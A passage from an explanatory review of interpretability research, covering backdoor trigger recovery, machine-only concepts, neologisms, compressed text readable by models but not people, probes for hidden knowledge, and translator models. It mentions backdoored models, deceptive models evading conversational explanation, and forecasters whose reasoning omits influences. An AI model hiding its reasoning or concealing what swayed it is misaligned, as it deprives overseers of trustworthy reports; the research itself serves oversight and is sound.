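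Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger code instead of the topic. These got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models, no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour. They compare this to reading a short program that scrambles its input and outputs "yes" if the result matches a stored string. A reader can see that the program may output "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so is very hard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly worry that a model may hold information, such as the trigger of a backdoor, in a form that it cannot put into words, and they are uncertain whether an NLA would detect it.

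## The case that people and models lack shared concepts

The fourth view is that models may also know things that are hard to write down because people have no words for the concepts involved. A backdoor's trigger may be hard to get out of a model, but anyone who found it could write it down. For concepts without words, searching for sentences, asking the model and translating its activations would all fail in the same way. These methods rely on existing words, so they would return the nearest familiar idea and leave out how the model's concept differs from it.

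Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat understanding a model as a problem of communication. They assume that people and models have different concepts, with some overlap. Researchers often look only for concepts in the overlap, such as grammar or sentiment, but those outside it may be more valuable. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players found very surprising, and it went on to win the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suppose that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still do not understand.

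Using a familiar word for a machine's concept can also lead people to overlook how it differs from their own. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which they called a sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from theirs in ways they have yet to discover. The proposal is therefore to coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines.

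A useful word leaves out most details but is still informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too precise to use again, and "thing" is too vague to tell anyone much. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want words for machine concepts to fall between these extremes, and they doubt that a complete map of a network's parts would amount to understanding. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, but they have not been able to explain how the worm works from the map alone.

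Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that people may be able to describe any unfamiliar concept with the words they have, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They reply that a short word is more useful because it can combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", which a paragraph can't do. This claim is more modest than their paper's title. A page of description might be enough for a medical researcher who wants to learn one pattern from a model.

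Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between people's concepts and models' concepts will widen as models surpass people, since people do not yet know how to do what such models do. They are responding to the view that the gap will close by itself as models improve, but they do not measure it. Even with a new word for a concept, people still have to learn what the word means.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

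In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn such concepts. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

The researchers took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the stronger version's chosen continuation with continuations it had rejected. They assumed that a concept behind the choice corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Write z⁺ₜ for the activation at step t of the chosen continuation and z⁻ₜ for the activation at the same step of a rejected one. They looked for a list of weights v, with most entries at zero, such that

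v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the activations had only three entries. The chosen continuation gave (2, 5, 1) and then (1, 6, 2), and the rejected one gave (3, 1, 2) and then (2, 2, 1). The weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy the condition, because 5 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 2. Whatever the second entry represents may then be the reason for the plan. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

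This produces many candidates, some of which fit only a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the relevant moves, training it on some example positions and testing it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For a second filter, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games. They kept a candidate only if combinations of the AlphaZero activations could reproduce v more accurately than combinations of the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The second filter is only a rough test of novelty, since an idea that people know but rarely play could pass it.

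Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn three or four concepts each. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no description of the concept, and finally they solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Their percentages and puzzle totals imply these counts:

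| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle. All of them saw AlphaZero's continuations between the two tests, so there was no comparison group to show whether the second set of puzzles was easier. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

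In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to its final square. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. On another concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but missed its move in a later puzzle. The researchers conclude that the player probably did not learn the concept.

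These results are the best support for the fourth view, because the examples conveyed something to people that nobody had put into words for them. But the grandmaster could explain the purpose of the bishop move in ordinary chess terms after seeing it. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in when it treats a concept as relevant. Human players learn rules such as getting the king to safety early, and AlphaZero breaks them more readily. If so, AlphaZero may be combining familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways that existing words can describe.

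The study also covers only one chess system and four exceptional players. AlphaZero learned without human games, whereas language models learn mostly from human-written text, so their concepts may be closer to ours. A casual player may be unable to learn a pattern that a grandmaster can pick up from four examples.

### Giving a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the proposal for new words into practice with a language model. The model converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before the first layer. The researchers add a word the model has never seen and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

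The training examples define the word by its use. A prompt might read "How do I get promoted? Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. Each prompt is paired with one answer that has the chosen property and one ordinary answer. Training adjusts the word's embedding to make answers with the property more likely. The researchers then ask the model what the word means, a step they call self-verbalization. For one word, trained on incorrect answers, the model gave a definition that began with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had not been trained on a description of the word.

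To check a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and see whether the same behaviour follows. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and training examples that the definition closes:

score = (x − ordinary) / (training − ordinary).

For example, ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the training examples for short answers averaged 90. A definition that brought the average down to about 439 words, halfway between the two, would score 50 per cent.

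They tried seven properties with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They asked it for one-word synonyms. They also asked it twelve open questions, and a stronger model summarised its answers as a longer definition.

| Property | New word | Longer definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
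| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer definitions did nearly as well as the words themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a model what it learned from examples. But a definition can produce the same behaviour as a word without having the same meaning. The definition for wrong answers, which scored 127 per cent, is to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies would be wrong, though perhaps not in the same way as the training examples. The definitions may also depend partly on the model that wrote the summaries. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the word that produced "like", this model detected how often Gemma used "like" in its replies.

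Some synonyms affected Gemma in ways that people would not have guessed. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer produced some flattery.

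Part of this may come from the words the training started from. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as synonyms for the finished word. The word that produced "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The synonyms appear to reflect the starting words at least as much as what the training added. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, though it comes from what the researchers call an informal experiment.

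The researchers had to know which properties they wanted in order to create the examples, so all seven have plain English names. The experiment shows that models can use familiar words in unfamiliar ways, but it doesn't show that they have concepts people lack. Another word comes closer to a machine concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Requests with this word succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. A person can use the word to ask for such answers without knowing what they have in common.

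Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would count this as progress, since they judge a new word by whether it helps people and models communicate usefully, for example by giving people control over the model. They accept that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. A word that only the model understands is of limited use to someone who wants to know what the model has learned.

### Text that works for models and not for people

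Whole texts can have the same problem as the word "lack". In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents without keeping them readable. The results, which they call BabelTele, mix abbreviations, symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages. By their measure, these texts preserved 99.5 per cent of the meaning at 27.9 per cent of the original length.

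They then compared human and machine readers on 10 long passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. University students answered less accurately from BabelTele than from the original passages, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. BabelTele is also far from the English that models normally produce. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, was 9.6 for the originals, 11.3 for ordinary summaries and 176.6 for BabelTele when measured with Llama-3-8B.

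Models do not read compressed text equally well. In a test with 214 questions, a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent correctly from the original texts, 90 per cent from versions compressed by GPT-5.4 or Claude, 79 per cent from its own versions and 70 per cent from Kimi's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the compressed text is not a universal code. Some of the variation may reflect how much each model cut, since GPT-5.4 compressed less than the others in a related test.

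The original passages were in ordinary English, and people could understand everything in them before a model compressed the text. The obstacle is the notation, so this finding is not evidence that models think in terms people cannot follow. Like iPrompt's winning prompt for film reviews, it is more of a warning about tests in which a model is the reader.

Even ordinary prose from models can be hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) examines chat, coding and essays by recent models and finds that many of these models overuse features that make sentences hard for people to process, such as turning nouns into verbs ("to footnote").

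### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from its moves and could not ask it questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models should teach people in conversation. The model would track what a person knows and where she is confused, and would offer explanations before she asked. Over many exchanges, she would come to understand better how the model works.

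In one of their hypothetical examples, a language model with AlphaZero's skill detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It names a new chess concept "super_chess_37", designs puzzles around it and answers the player's questions. In another, a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failures and discussions, points out patterns that the developers have overlooked.

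This approach sacrifices completeness for an account of the model that suits the person. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. They think methods that examine a model's internals are better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers altering a model's internals while it explains what has changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence that the researchers can see.

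Evaluating such a method requires a person, because the person's replies determine what the model explains next. Two people may have quite different conversations, and someone who has already learned a concept cannot repeat the test as a new learner. Kim and colleagues think that language models could stand in for people to some extent, but that measuring results, such as whether developers fix a model faster, remains critical. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses language models as readers in its tests of interpretability, and acknowledges that it is unclear how well these tests measure what people can understand. The students who struggled with BabelTele are a reason to take that doubt seriously.

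### What a short text has to leave out

*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) cites several kinds of evidence that language can be an unreliable guide to a model's computation, both in the text the model writes and in the linguistic features that researchers extract from its internals. A stronger claim would be that any translation into language must lose information, even if people invent new words.

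A simple count seems to support the stronger claim. Suppose that an activation consists of 4,000 numbers and that each takes 16 bits to store, for a total of 64,000 bits. An explanation of 500 word pieces, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most

500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits.

There are far more possible activations than possible explanations, so some activations must share an explanation. Most possible activations may never occur, but those that do could still far outnumber the possible explanations.

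The limit comes from the length of the text, though, not from language. A printout of all 4,000 numbers would be a complete translation, but no person could learn anything from it. So the stronger claim is false as it stands, but a similar one is true: a text short enough to be useful to a person usually has to leave things out.

Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Let Q be the answer to her question, M the model's internals and T the text. For that question, the translation loses

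I(Q; M) − I(Q; T),

which can be zero even if the text omits nearly everything else. Suppose that a developer wants to know whether her model judges film reviews by length or by sentiment, and thinks the two equally likely. The answer is worth 1 bit. An explanation with room for 8,300 bits can easily include it, so if the explanation leaves it out, lack of space is no excuse. A text could equally preserve 99 per cent of the bits and omit the one she needs.

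Other questions have answers that may be too long for any readable text. Barnes worried about one example, the full instructions for labelling photographs. For such questions, the loss is serious, and new words would help only if they made the answer much shorter.

The medical researcher has a different problem, because she cannot ask by name about a pattern that nobody has noticed. A translation could correctly answer every question she thinks of and still leave the pattern out. The method of Schut and colleagues can get around this by testing whether people do better on new cases after seeing examples, even if nobody can name what they have learned. In chess, AlphaZero's strength was a good reason to treat its moves as correct, but the medical researcher would still have to check the pattern against patients' outcomes.

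## How much models know that they do not say

Whether to ask a model or read its internals depends partly on how much its answers leave out. If the answers include nearly everything the model knows, asking is enough, and a translator only adds work and new errors. But some results suggest that they don't. Models with a backdoor responded to its trigger but could not name it, and Qwen usually judged authors' ages better from explanations of its activations than from the authors' own text. To measure the gap, researchers first need to define what it means for a model to know something.

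### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer is poor evidence of what a model knows. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have given "Canberra" almost the same probability. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge of a question by how well a model ranks many possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct answer scores higher:

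K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

They compute K once with scores from the model's output probabilities and once with scores from a probe, a small classifier trained to judge from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. If the probe's K is clearly higher than any K computed from the outputs, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

Suppose that a model receives the question about Australia, and someone collects three correct answers and four incorrect ones:

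| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Canberra, Australia | Yes | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Perth | No | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Brisbane | No | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 12 pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above three wrong answers, "Canberra, Australia" above two and "The city of Canberra" above none, so K is 5/12, or 0.42. The probe's scores rank the first two correct answers above all four wrong ones and the third above three, so K is 11/12, or 0.92.

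Part of this gap comes from wording. The answer "the city of Canberra" is improbable because few people would phrase it that way, regardless of what the model has learned about Australia. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used two further output scores. The first adjusts the answer's probability for its length. The second is the probability that the model replies "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct.

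The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. They added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the probe on separate questions, so it could not have memorised the answers to these.

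The probe ranked answers better than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than the best output score's, a relative increase such as from 0.50 to 0.70. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best output score was always the probability of "True", so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

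For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. This fell to 7.2 per cent when the test also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent.

A probe that only favored probable answers would have ranked the added answers near the bottom, so this shortcut cannot explain the result. But the added answers came from a reference database and the wrong ones came from the model, so a difference in style could have helped the probe tell them apart.

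One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, which counts as perfect knowledge. But it gave the correct answer "Volvo" a score of 0.080, barely above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". K depends only on the order of the answers, not on how close their scores are.

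This kind of knowledge is also hard to get out of a model. When Gekhman and colleagues chose whichever of the model's own answers the probe scored highest, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32.0 per cent when they added the missing reference answers to the choices, but a person who already had those would not need the model. The probe can check a proposed answer, but the medical researcher looking for an unnoticed pattern would have none to propose.

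### Answers lost at the last step

A model can compute the right verdict and reflect it in its output probabilities, yet still give the wrong answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that this accounts for most of what others call hidden knowledge.

Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. However, a probe on its activations could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones with a ranking score of 0.96. This score is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher number than a randomly chosen invalid one, and guessing would score 0.5.

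The outputs also contained most of this information. Let m be the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. Suppose m is usually about 6 for valid conclusions and about 4 for invalid ones. The model will then accept everything, even though a cut-off at 5 would separate most of the cases. In the experiment, m had a ranking score of 0.89, and fitting a single cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect without requiring access to probabilities or activations.

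The probe's remaining advantage over m shrank as models grew, from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.008 for one with 8 billion weights. A probe still gave the right verdict on 63 per cent of the 82 conclusions that a model with 4 billion weights got wrong.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the answers, and K depends only on that order. The two studies also tested different abilities, since Gekhman and colleagues asked models to recall obscure facts and the other study asked them to judge an argument in the prompt. A model may well leave unsaid more of what it remembers than of what it has just worked out, but nobody has shown this with both tasks in one experiment.

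Villuri and colleagues give another reason for caution about probes. They had models write their own conclusions, then tested how well probes could predict which were correct. On new kinds of argument, the probes did no better than ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format. The models' errors were often fragments, so a reader could have spotted many of them without a probe.

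### What forecasters leave out

Models that predict events state a confidence as well as an answer, so researchers can also compare that confidence with the model's internals. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about the news, such as where a court hearing will take place. The model usually receives several news articles with each question, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a probability.

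They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its forecast would prove correct. To compare the probe with the stated probabilities, they grouped forecasts by confidence and measured the calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in group b and N is the total. Suppose that a model makes 100 forecasts at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 come true, and 100 at 50 per cent, of which 50 come true. Its error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10.

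On 3,020 forecasts, the error was 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. When the model stated 93 per cent, it was right only 70 per cent of the time, and readers already tend to overrate models' answers. But the probe was no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones, with a ranking score of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for the stated probabilities. Its percentages were more accurate because it had learned from the outcomes of earlier questions. A table converting each stated probability into its usual success rate might have improved accuracy about as much.

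Evidence from two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, is somewhat stronger. Probes reduced calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air, and also ranked forecasts better. After the researchers excluded cases where the written reasoning gave away the answer or its probability, the ranking advantage remained clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster's reasoning shows which articles influenced it. They removed one article at a time, 1,303 times, and averaged the stated probability over three runs with and without the article. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23 per cent, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same prompt. When the researchers instead inserted an invented, misleading article, the model adopted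 its claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5 per cent of questions.

The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84 per cent of cases, and in 79 per cent of the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same. Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector because it responds to influences that the reasoning leaves out. But the test involves running the model with and without the article, and anyone who does that can see the influence by comparing the two stated forecasts. Some of the 5-point shifts may also be due to chance, since each average comes from three runs.

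Silico, an AI research platform made by the company Goodfire, ran these experiments autonomously with human feedback. Goodfire researchers are among the authors and developed the type of probe used in the main comparison. The authors say they carefully reviewed all the designs and findings, but the results would be more convincing if an outside group replicated them.

### What a model is ready to put into words

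In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked what internal content a model can put into words at all, rather than comparing its internals with one particular answer. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation h affects the model's final layer, at the same position and later ones. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gives a table of numbers J for each layer. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

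scores = softmax(W × norm(J h)).

Here norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say at some point. Each word has its own direction in the activations, and only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time.

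The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept, such as a sport, into a part built from these word directions and a remainder. The word part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and swapped the pattern for its chosen sport with the pattern for another. When they swapped only the word part, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the remainder, equally strongly, this happened 5 per cent of the time. When they also stopped the new concept from re-entering the word part in later layers, swapping the remainder had no effect.

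The 93 per cent is a share of variance, which measures how much the numbers differ. One fact may take up many or few of those numbers, so the figure does not mean that Claude leaves 93 per cent of its knowledge unsaid. Much of that variance seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping. The lens also identifies only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary entry, so it could miss concepts for which people have no word.

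The question also affects which information a model has ready for speech. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not change where the model broke its lines. So the model can use information without having it ready for speech, and can still report it if someone thinks to ask.

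### When a probe can read what the model does not use

The main objection to all measurements with probes is that a probe is itself a trained model. It may learn the task from its training examples, and so succeed even if the model under study never computes the answer. For example, a powerful enough probe could work out a sentence's grammar from activations that only identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Suppose that a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it might just memorise that "walk" goes with "verb". For a control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed, so that "walk" might always be an "adverb". They train the same kind of probe on these labels and calculate

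selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If one probe scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control, its selectivity is 5 points, and much of its accuracy may come from memorisation. A simpler probe that scores 96 and 70 has a selectivity of 26 points and is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

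The right control depends on which shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will lead to success when transplanted. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. For the control probes, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 comparisons at the layers the study focused on, with an average advantage in ranking score of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

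Control tasks can also give the wrong result. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74 per cent on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective. A probe can easily look up a word's random label if the activation identifies the word, which contradicts the method's assumption that activations cannot contain what a random task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* adds that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation, whereas real grammar requires context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb.

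Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues give a clear example where such information has no effect on the task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked the model to continue the passage or to name a famous author who wrote in its language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

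This experiment is a causal intervention, in which researchers change a model's internal content and see whether the output changes. Interventions can also show that a model uses something it never says. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal content changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

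The failures are harder to interpret because the model may not use the concept in those cases, or may represent it in a direction that the lens misses. A successful intervention shows that the content can change the answer, but it may also put the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce.

Interventions are an awkward way to test for hidden knowledge. If Gemma never answers "Volvo Buses", whatever the probe detects did not determine its answer, so an intervention that had no effect would not prove that Gemma lacked the knowledge. This matters less to the medical researcher, who could benefit even from a pattern that the model never uses. But she would still need the controls to know whether the model or the probe had learned the pattern.

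### A gap between one probe and one prompt

Reports of hidden knowledge often give a percentage, as if it were a fixed property of the model. What researchers measure is

gap = K(this probe) − K(this prompt and output score).

A better probe might detect more of what the model knows, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the gap for that prompt, apart from sampling error and any knowledge that comes from the probe rather than the model. In the Australia example, the gap is 11/12 − 5/12, or 0.50. A probe that ranked every pair correctly would widen it to 7/12, or 0.58.

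A better way of asking narrows the gap. If the model gets 9 of the 12 pairs right when asked whether each answer is true, the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.17, though nothing inside the model has changed. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but they could test only three, with one wording of each question, because the experiment already took a lot of computation. Their estimate of 40 per cent could be too low, because they used a simple linear probe, or too high, because another prompt might have got the model to express more of what it knows.

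The prompt can have a large effect. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Accuracy changed much more than the models' ranking of valid and invalid conclusions did. For one model, adjusting the cut-off for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points. With arbitrary letters as answers, however, some larger models ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards, and changing the cut-off could not fix this.

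A gap between what a model knows and what it says also doesn't show where the knowledge came from. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of what models know rarely check what the models saw in training. If a model's training text names the maker of a bus hundreds of times and the model never gives the name, something is wrong with how it answers. If the name never appeared there, a probe that ranks it first may be detecting the model's good guess based on similar companies, and the model has not withheld anything it learned from the data.

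## Whether a translation reports the model's knowledge or the translator's

A probe starts with no knowledge, but a translator model has already learned about history, sport and food from its own training. It can therefore describe an activation correctly without getting the information from that activation. Suppose someone gives it a target model's activations from a sentence about paella and asks which country the dish comes from. If it answers "Spain", the target model may have inferred this while reading the sentence and the translator may be reporting it, or the translator may have detected only that the sentence mentions paella and supplied "Spain" itself.

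In the second case a person learns nothing new about the target model, because she could have gotten the same answer by showing the sentence to any capable model. Li and colleagues tested whether translators convey privileged information, which they define as information someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

### Answering without the activations

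Li and colleagues studied Patchscopes, which needs no training, and a translator trained on LatentQA's questions. The target and the translator were copies of the same 8-billion-weight model, either Llama 3.1 or Ministral. In a typical trial, the target read a short text that mentioned a country, and the translator had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Earlier studies had used such questions, in six categories, as evidence that translation works.

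The check that Li and colleagues added is an input-only baseline: an ordinary copy of the model gets the text and the question, but no activations. These are the percentages of correct answers with Llama:

| Question | LatentQA translator | Patchscopes | Input only | Rebuilt input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 31 | 82 | 82 |
| Food's country | 45 | 21 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 41 | 59 | 58 |
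| Athlete's sport | 84 | 73 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's maker | 67 | 32 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 28 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

On average, the baseline did as well as the trained translator. With Ministral, the baseline scored 68 per cent, the trained translator 61 and Patchscopes 27. Patchscopes did badly even though the researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the translator in turn and counted a question as correct if any of the resulting answers was right.

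Despite the tie, the trained translator must use the activations, because they are its only source of information about the text. But the test cannot show whether it reads the currency from them or reads only the country and supplies the currency itself.

The last column shows that finding the country would have been enough. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. When the activations came from every position, the rebuilt texts matched the originals almost word for word, and the answers were about as good as the translator's in most categories. Patchscopes reads only one activation, and texts rebuilt from one activation were much less accurate. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so,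 answers based on these texts matched Patchscopes in about half the categories.

The wording of the question can also influence a translation. For a text about a New Zealand coin, the researchers asked what the official currency was and added that it must be the shekel. The trained translator replied that it was "indeed the Shekel". When they suggested the forint less firmly, it corrected them to the New Zealand dollar.

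### Invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target had learned and the translator had not. They invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They had other language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each person, then fine-tuned the target, but not the translator, on these texts. The target then read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the translator had to state the person's country and favourite things from the target's activations.

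This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the facts suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The second version shuffles the facts among the people, so Aziz comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. The third uses invented words for both the names and the facts, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

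Averaged over the six attributes, the percentages of correct answers with Llama were:

| Version | Input only | LatentQA translator | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts suit the names | 15.2 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Shuffled facts | 1.2 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Invented words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

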